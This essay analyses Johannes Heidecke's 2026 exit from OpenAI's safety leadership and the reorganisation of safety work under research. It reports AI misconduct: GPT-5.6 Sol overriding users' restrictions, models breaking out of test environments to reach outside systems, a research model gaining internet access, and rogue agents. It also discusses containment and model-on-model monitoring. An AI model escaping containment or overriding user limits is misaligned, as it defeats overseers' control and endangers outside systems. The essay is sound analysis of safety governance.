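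Achiam had just announced on X that he would leave on 24 July, as 秦 (2026) reported on 8 July in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*. *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (智东西, 2026) gives the same date as his last working day. Chang's description also fits Achiam better, since he had been a safety researcher and then worked with OpenAI's policy staff.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a critical newsletter article, gives the only date for Heidecke's own departure, "at the end of July". That may be right, or it may be a loose version of Achiam's date. On 13 July, Business Insider still described Heidecke as about to leave, and on 14 August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his exit among earlier ones. He probably left between those two dates, but the evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

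### No reason from Heidecke

Heidecke gave no public reason for leaving. Business Insider noted on 13 July that he had made no public statement since the news came out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of its article. No later statement from him on X or LinkedIn has been found, and it is unclear what he has done since.

Engadget mentions a memo in which Heidecke told staff he was leaving, and says Wired had seen it. But the only memo in Wired's article is Chen's. Zeff writes only that Heidecke "told staff", which could have been in a meeting or a message. Engadget probably conflated Heidecke's announcement with Chen's memo.

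OpenAI told Business Insider that Heidecke decided to leave while the company was bringing safety work closer to the rest of its research, but it did not say why he left. Its account is equally consistent with him objecting to the new structure or leaving for unrelated reasons.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. Wired says he left after the reorganisation. The Next Web puts the restructuring after his exit in its subheading and before it in the article. Chen's plan included an interim head, so OpenAI must have decided at least that part after it knew the job would be vacant, but it may have decided the rest much earlier.

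Heidecke's silence isn't evidence of whether he left on good or bad terms. Lilian Weng, his predecessor, praised OpenAI when she left, and Andrea Vallone of the model policy team left without publicly criticising the company. But people who leave a company on bad terms often say nothing.

### What OpenAI said

In his explanation to staff, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had shortened the time between releases and left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

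In his public statement, he thanked Heidecke for his contributions and said that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". He told Business Insider that he was looking forward to a new phase of research and safety under Glaese. He did not evaluate Heidecke's work in either statement.

The memo is the more informative of the two because Chen was writing for people who knew the work and would have noticed an empty phrase. It also bears on the April 2025 dispute over testing time, in which Heidecke defended OpenAI's balance between speed and thoroughness. Fifteen months later, his superior told staff that faster releases had made safety harder to manage. Heidecke may still have been right in 2025, but the pressure the testers described had evidently grown.

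An OpenAI spokesperson gave Business Insider the general argument for the change. According to IT之家's account of the statement, the company can make good decisions about safety only if it understands what its models can do, and good decisions about research only if it understands the consequences for safety. The first claim is hard to dispute, because nobody can design safeguards against an ability they don't know a model has. The second is more of a promise, because it depends on researchers changing their plans when the consequences look bad.

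OpenAI also defined safety broadly, as reducing AI's harmful effects while bringing out its benefits. If a product's benefits are part of safety, then delaying the product also counts against safety, and a team that wants a delay has to justify losing those benefits, which it might not otherwise have had to do. The English original may be more careful than the translation, so the wording shouldn't carry too much weight, but it shows why critics care about who weighs the benefits against the harms.

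### The other changes that summer

Heidecke left a company that was changing much of its senior staff:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Early April | Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, goes on medical leave |
| 8 June | OpenAI confidentially submits draft papers for a share offering |
| 8 July | Achiam announces that he will leave on 24 July |
| Week of 6 July | Simo tells staff that she will give up her post |
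| 10 July | Wired reports Heidecke's departure and the new safety structure |
| July, exact day unclear | Sandhini Agarwal leaves |

Agarwal's exit matters most for safety. Axios describes her as a former leader of AI safety teams at OpenAI, and she chaired the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025. It is unclear whether she still chaired it in July 2026. If she did, then within about a month OpenAI lost both the head of the group that ran the tests and the chair of the committee that judged the results. A replacement can learn the written rules quickly, but would need longer to learn how earlier borderline cases were argued.

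Achiam had much less to do with launches. He joined in 2017 as a 25-year-old intern, became a safety researcher and later led the Mission Alignment team. In 2018 he warned Elon Musk in person that racing to build AGI would sacrifice safety. Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam's colleagues had a golden trophy made in his honour. Achiam wrote in his farewell that he had no particular reason for leaving but had thought about it for a long time, and that it now seemed possible to pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading laboratory. He had a short handover with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures.

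Simo's reasons were medical. She told staff in April that she had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition, and had put off tests and treatment to avoid missing a day of work, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the product teams while she was away. In July the company made that arrangement permanent and also put him in charge of sales and marketing strategy.

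Brockman's wider role raises much the same question as the change to the safety teams. According to a second-hand account, he had also taken over security in March. If so, one person was now in charge of protecting OpenAI's models, building products from them and selling those products. Combining these jobs may speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer senior people whose job is to object to them.

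OpenAI was planning a share offering at the time. Investors had last valued it at $852 billion, and it hoped to list at up to $1 trillion, perhaps in 2027, according to 秦. Shortly after it filed its draft papers, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed it about advertising, user data and internal policies. OpenAI therefore had good reason to word its statements about safety carefully, which may be why the ones about Heidecke contain so little information. There is no evidence that the offering was connected to his decision.

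### How unusual the turnover was

Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety work since May 2024, with Heidecke the latest. The analyst Andrew Curran compared the job of safety chief to the cursed teaching post in the Harry Potter books, which no one holds for more than a year. Gizmodo drew up a similar timeline and wrote that what keeps happening inside the company is "anyone's guess".

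The cases on the list differ widely. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage openly voiced doubts about OpenAI, while Ilya Sutskever praised the company's progress as he left. Aleksander Madry is included although he stopped leading Preparedness almost two years before leaving OpenAI in May 2026. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* puts Heidecke fifth or sixth, "depending on how you count", and argues that the count matters less than the structure.

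Other parts of OpenAI were also losing people. Three executives, including the head of the video app Sora, announced their departures in April, and the head of enterprise sales left in June (Fortune, 2026). In August the company lost its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer (Fortune, 2026). Heidecke's exit alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to safety. The longer record is better evidence, because turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders was already high in 2024. Whatever the reasons, the company kept changing who was responsible for work that depends heavily on experience.

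### The case for putting safety inside research

The people who train a model make many of the choices that determine how it will behave, such as which data to use and what to reward, long before anyone writes a safety report. A safety team that is involved from the start can change the plan, rather than asking for more training later, which takes time and money, or putting filters around the finished model.

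OpenAI's experience supports this. When the team decided how heavily to reward users' approval before the April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, someone who understood the danger of that reward could have objected. OpenAI suspected that training GPT-5.6 Sol to be persistent had made it more willing to override users' restrictions. If so, the fault lay in the training goal, and a filter added at the end would not remove it. The choice of training data matters most for open models like gpt-oss, because outsiders can undo any refusals taught later.

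Faster releases strengthen the argument. A separate team has time to find a problem, report it and wait for a repair if the company tests a model for six months, but if testing lasts only days, almost any serious problem found at the end will be found too late to fix before release.

There was also a gap between the two groups' responsibilities. Heidecke's staff tested and safeguarded models, while Glaese's worked on alignment, and the worst findings on Sol concerned misalignment in a product that was about to ship. With both groups under her, Glaese could decide who should fix such a fault and move people to do it. She came from within the company's safety work, where she had led alignment research, and Jain had managed safety teams.

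According to 智东西, OpenAI had also tried over the previous year to break down the barriers between its researchers and its policy staff, and several researchers, including Boaz Barak and Noam Brown, said they had taken part in policy work. The July change seems to reflect a general belief at OpenAI that specialists do better work when they aren't kept apart, rather than a plan aimed at safety alone.

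### The case for keeping it separate

Critics accept that early involvement is useful. They worry about what happens when a safety team has been involved from the start, has made its case, and still thinks the model isn't ready. They argue that the team then needs to be heard by someone who doesn't lose from a delay, whereas a research division exists to produce models.

If Jain's staff found a week before a launch that a model sometimes deletes users' files, she would have to convince Glaese, who would then have to convince Chen, who is answerable for the model. Their warning could weaken along the way even if everyone acted in good faith. One manager might ask for another test, and the next might accept a warning in the system card instead of a repair. By the time Sam Altman heard about the problem, it could look like a disagreement that the research organisation had already settled. A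 head of safety who reported directly to Altman could at least present the original case to him.

The same problem applies to resources, though less visibly. Testing a model thoroughly takes computing power and skilled staff, which research teams also need to train the next one. When a single executive divides these resources, safety teams have to compete for a share of that executive's budget, and outsiders will probably never learn which of their requests were refused.

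Chen's memo gives the critics some support, because he treated the faster pace as a fact that the safety teams had to organise around. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* says his sentence about this "deserves careful reading". If shorter release cycles are making safety harder to coordinate, one obvious remedy is to lengthen them. An independent head of safety would be better placed to propose that than someone whose superiors had set the pace.

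The April 2025 update complicates both sides' arguments. By employees' account, the Model Behavior team was close enough to the work to notice the flattery but couldn't stop the release, which is the critics' point. Yet the update's popularity with users outweighed the team's doubts, and the head of ChatGPT oversaw the release. A safety team backed by the chief research officer might have done better against the product side than a small independent one.

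The Next Web also mentions the Safety Fellowship that OpenAI launched on 6 April, which invites outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company. Fellows may be freer than employees to publish awkward findings. That independence in research has some value, but the critics are asking for independence in decisions about launches.

### What July changed

OpenAI reportedly moved safety into research in March 2026, when Chen took over direct oversight of safety from Altman. Both arguments assume that the move happened in July.

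| Period | Head of Safety Systems | Managers between that person and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to March 2026 | Heidecke | Probably none |
| March to July 2026 | Heidecke | Chen |
| From July 2026 | Jain, as interim head | Glaese and Chen |

The first two rows are less certain than the third. If they are right, the July reorganisation added a second manager between the head of Safety Systems and the chief executive, and brought Heidecke's group and alignment research together under one person.

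The critics' main complaint therefore applies more to March than to July. Safety stopped reporting directly to Altman while Heidecke was still in charge, and hardly anyone outside the company paid attention until he left. OpenAI's case for the July change is also narrower than Chen's statement suggests. Safety had already been part of Chen's organisation for about three months, so the benefit had to come from combining it with alignment and from whatever authority Glaese had over the teams that train models. It is unclear how far that authority extended beyond her own alignment staff.

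The Next Web calls Glaese's post newly created, but its title had a precedent, since Weng was vice president of research and safety when she left in November 2024. Heidecke took over Safety Systems from her but, as far as is known, did not get the wider title. The duties may have differed, since there is no evidence that Weng ran alignment research. Still, OpenAI had already tried a joint post and then gone about 20 months without one. The Next Web counts the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. None of these structures is likely to have lasted long enough for the company to learn whether it worked.

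The formal rules on launches seem to have stayed the same, since Zeff's account of the memo mentions no change to them. Jain therefore had at least as much formal power over launches as Heidecke, who never had a veto, but she was further down the reporting line from the person who decides on them.

GPT-5.6 is the closest thing to a test of the arrangement, since OpenAI finished preparing it while safety was reportedly under Chen. Its safety report contained findings that embarrassed the company, so safety staff inside research could evidently still publish bad news. OpenAI then released the model on schedule despite the findings, as far as outsiders can tell. Supporters of the arrangement can cite the report, and critics can cite the release. But even a fully separate safety team could only have argued for a delay, because OpenAI had set no limit in advance on misaligned actions. With such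 a limit, even a team deep inside research could show that a model had failed.

The board is the other check that doesn't depend on Chen. OpenAI had promised the directors on its Safety and Security Committee regular contact with the safety teams. The extra layer of management matters much less than critics fear if the head of Safety Systems can speak to those directors without Glaese or Chen present, but the critics are right to worry if the directors hear about safety mainly from the head of research. It is unclear which is the case.

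## Evidence from former staff and from the months after he left

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of internal test environments and reached outside systems. The company disclosed this in late July, when Heidecke either was working his last weeks there or had already left.

The Next Web reports that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. If so, much of it happened while Heidecke ran Safety Systems, which is why its start date matters more than the date OpenAI disclosed it. That doesn't make it his failure, because Security had its own head and it is unclear which teams ran or monitored the test environments. In August Mowshowitz blamed the company as a whole, writing of "total failures of its infrastructure and supervision", and he was still waiting for OpenAI's full post-mortem. Holding a particular manager responsible would require knowing who designed the environments,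 who monitored them, and whether anyone had ignored a warning.

### Whether OpenAI split up the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

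In both accounts, a different specialist leads the work on each risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether specialists without a dedicated head still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. It is unclear whether he is the research leader for self-improvement whom OpenAI had in mind.

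The dispute concerns the period after Heidecke left, or at most his last days. But OpenAI had also split the work among several teams in 2025, while he was head, before it looked for one person to run it. By August 2026 it had returned to that arrangement, which it had apparently found inadequate, though this time it named Jain as the person the leaders reported to.

This arrangement has some advantages. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while a specialist who sits with the engineers can get a fault fixed. The main disadvantage is that some dangers involve more than one subject. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can also work alone for days, but a cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each see only one of those abilities. According to OpenAI, Jain is responsible for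 considering such risks together, and may also have to run the rest of Safety Systems.

In July she was interim head of Safety Systems, but about six weeks later the spokesperson called her "head of safety", without "interim". OpenAI may have confirmed her in the post, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. "Head of safety" probably means head of Safety Systems, since Mia Glaese already had the wider job of vice president of research and safety.

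### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most capable models several times that summer and autumn:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Slowed its next model | The model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Possibly part of the same response |
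| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| About 1 October | Shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed OpenAI's own safety tests |

The Next Web reported the slowdown in early August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported the pause announced on the 18th. OpenAI itself gave the September dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Constantin (2026) reported the decision about Astra in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. OpenAI also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

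The step in early August is the hardest to judge. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but The Next Web reports only that OpenAI "slowed" this one. Whether slowing it met the requirement depends on what work continued and whether OpenAI had specified those safeguards by then.

OpenAI changed its procedures after the September pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

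The review before internal use fills a gap in the framework, which dealt mainly with public releases. The models that broke out in July were still being tested, so a review just before launch would have come too late to contain them.

OpenAI held up its models at least twice in training and once before a launch while safety staff reported to the head of research. These pauses are evidence against the fear, raised by critics of placing safety inside research, that a research division would never delay its own models. A research chief who also oversees safety can stop a training run directly, whereas an independent head of safety would have to persuade him or appeal to his superiors.

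But OpenAI stopped training only after something had gone wrong, and the September episode came weeks after the August pause, so the first repairs had left at least one flaw. By then, House Democrats had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic about rogue agents, and a British regulator had said it was monitoring the problem. Almost any organisational structure might have produced a pause under that much outside attention. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, as The Next Web notes, so it could have come from Sam Altman or the board as easily as from the merged safety organisation.

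Astra is the better evidence for the merged structure, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. Three months earlier, the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite troubling findings about its behaviour. Perhaps Astra's results were much worse, or perhaps the events of July had made everyone more careful. On balance, the pauses count slightly in favour of the merged structure. They disprove the strongest form of the criticism, that safety staff placed under research couldn't stop anything, but they can't show that a separate team would have done worse.

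### What unnamed staff said

Wired reported in August 2026 that unnamed current and former employees blamed pressure to release products. According to Axios, Wired also described a messy reorganisation of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. The complaint about pressure could apply to Heidecke's time in the role as well as the weeks after he left, while the complaint about the reorganisation mostly concerns those later weeks.

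People have good reasons to speak anonymously about an employer. Critics may lose their jobs, and staff who own shares in a company about to go public also have money at stake. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source was in the meetings or heard about them secondhand, whether the source had just lost an argument, or whether two newspapers spoke to the same people.

An anonymous source with a very different opinion told Axios that people saw the summer's departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The article covered the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer as well as safety staff, and the source did not single out Heidecke, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a verdict on him.

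The claim about pressure deserves more weight because it fits the testers' complaints of April 2025, employees' accounts of that month's GPT-4o update, and Mark Chen's July memo. Nothing comparable supports the claim of underperformance in Heidecke's case. Still, general pressure doesn't establish that OpenAI released a particular model too early.

The complaint is also older than Heidecke's tenure. Jan Leike made it when he resigned in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". His worries about the culture had begun before the board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023. Leike repeated his complaint about shiny products to the Financial Times in 2026, but he had left more than two years earlier, so he did not see the later launches from inside.

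So Heidecke did not create this pressure. The anonymous accounts offer little evidence about whether he reduced it, resisted it or gave in to it.

### David Robinson's essay

The most useful testimony comes from a named source, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

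Robinson must therefore have joined in about the spring of 2023. Heidecke was head of Safety Systems for a little under half of Robinson's time at OpenAI. Roughly as much came before, and the last two or three months came after. It is unclear which 12 launches Robinson worked on, but OpenAI was releasing models faster by 2025, so most of them probably date from Heidecke's period. His essay is evidence about that period and the months after it.

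Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, watches what happens, and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He grants that this has worked as a way to build a business, writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). But he argues that the method makes failures inevitable, and that each failure can do more damage as models become more capable. He cites OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue in testing. He also thinks that abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, and wants companies to put more into safety expertise and research before they build anything stronger.

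He asks readers to imagine autonomous agents that behave like ransomware gangs, run around the clock and lock hospitals' computers. This is a forecast, but it explains why he thinks the old method is no longer enough. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in about a day by restoring an earlier version, but it could not recall a program that had copied itself to other people's machines.

Trial and error has some merit, however. OpenAI learned how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent by studying real conversations, and no test before launch could have measured that. Learning from use makes sense if the harm is small, shows up quickly and can be undone. Some of the harm to ChatGPT's users met none of those conditions, so Robinson's argument is persuasive even without rogue agents.

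Robinson saw the pace of launches firsthand. Assembling a safety report means chasing the results, so he would have known when a test finished late or a doubt went unresolved. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks is needed. He had less direct knowledge to support his claim that AI companies in general are not "nearly careful enough", because it also covers OpenAI's rivals.

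He is more believable because he helped write the rules and does not seem to hold a grudge. He said his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". According to The News International, he thinks regulations and new laws won't be enough because the problem is the culture. For example, a hurried team can meet a testing requirement with a quick test.

The testimony is weak because it is general. In the press accounts, he doesn't name a launch that OpenAI should have delayed or a decision that Heidecke got wrong. He also doesn't accuse the company of hiding test results, which would have been a much more serious charge from the man who oversaw the reports. He may have thought the reports were honest but the decisions that followed them were careless.

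At about the same time, Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who later became chief scientist of the British government's AI institute, wrote in Time that he put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. His estimate is an opinion about the technology, not evidence of how OpenAI ran its launches under Heidecke or anyone else.

### The comparison with nuclear plants

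Robinson wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Jackson Chen (2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that no single human mistake can lead to a disaster. According to Constantin, Robinson wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Chen's headline emphasizes regulation, which fits badly with Robinson's view that new laws would not be enough. He seems to be asking companies to adopt these industries' habits, whatever the law requires.

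Redundancy helps much less if the safeguards share a weakness, a doubt that also applied to the layers protecting ChatGPT agent. Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared weakness makes several safeguards fail, and they try to prevent it by using different kinds of equipment in different places. This is harder for AI companies because they often use one language model to monitor another.

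The comparison is weaker on planning. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades and physicists understand why it can fail, whereas a laboratory changes its models every few months and can't fully explain what they will do. Robinson partly anticipates this, since he also calls for a new science of keeping dangerous autonomous systems under control. Until that science exists, a laboratory could copy a nuclear plant's caution but not the knowledge behind it, so caution would mostly mean going more slowly.

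Containment is the nuclear safety idea that applies best to AI. Nuclear operators assume that something inside the plant will go wrong and build walls to hold it. The breakout of July 2026 was a containment failure, and longer testing before release would not have prevented it by itself. OpenAI's ban on live internet access in training is close to what Robinson recommends.

### OpenAI's answer to Robinson

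A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

OpenAI's answer about pauses is a good response to the idea that nothing can slow the company down, because it had just ended a pause and had shelved Astra that same week. Its answer about security is less convincing as a reply to Robinson. He had complained that OpenAI strengthens its safeguards after problems emerge, and tightening security after a breakout is an example of that. Neither statement addressed his claim that staff have too little time between launches.

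OpenAI also does not openly oppose slowing down. Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the whole industry to do so. If every laboratory slowed down together, OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals. Robinson's criticism is harder for a company in a race to accept, because it would apply even if OpenAI had to slow down alone.

### Why later events are weak evidence about one manager

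It is tempting to compare OpenAI before and after Heidecke. If things got worse once he had gone, he must have been holding them together, and if OpenAI became more careful, he must have been too lax. Neither inference is sound, because too much else changed in the same three months:

| Time in 2026 | Models | Structure and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-July | GPT-5.6 goes on general release | Heidecke's exit becomes public, and Glaese takes over safety |
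| Late July | OpenAI discloses the breakout | Specialists by subject take over Preparedness work |
| August | The next model reaches Critical in cybersecurity | The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, leaves after less than a year |
| September to early October | A research model gains internet access, and Astra fails its tests | Robinson's resignation becomes public |

Isolating Heidecke's effect would require comparing similar models, under the same rules and with the same colleagues, before and after he left. That comparison is not available for OpenAI. The September models could do things the June models could not, so the same safeguards might have worked in June and failed in September without anyone becoming less competent.

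Decisions also take time to show results, because OpenAI spends months training a model and uses tests and data that staff prepared even earlier. Some of the models that caused trouble after July, and some that behaved well, must have been trained with methods developed under Heidecke. A failure in September could result from a choice he made in spring or from one his successors made. Likewise, if Heidecke's staff wrote the tests that Astra failed, people who had worked for him deserve part of the credit for stopping that launch.

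The number of known incidents is also misleading because OpenAI was looking much harder for them after July. If, for example, ten incidents occurred every month and staff went from noticing one to noticing five, the count would rise fivefold even though the models behaved no worse. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 institutions may partly result from such a search, in which case some of the incidents could date from months when Heidecke was still in charge.

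Documents from the time would be better evidence about him than anything that happened later. They could show what his teams reported before each launch, whether he asked for a delay, and who refused it. Robinson worked on those launches and could probably answer some of these questions, but in the passages of his essay that the press quoted, he writes about a culture rather than a manager.
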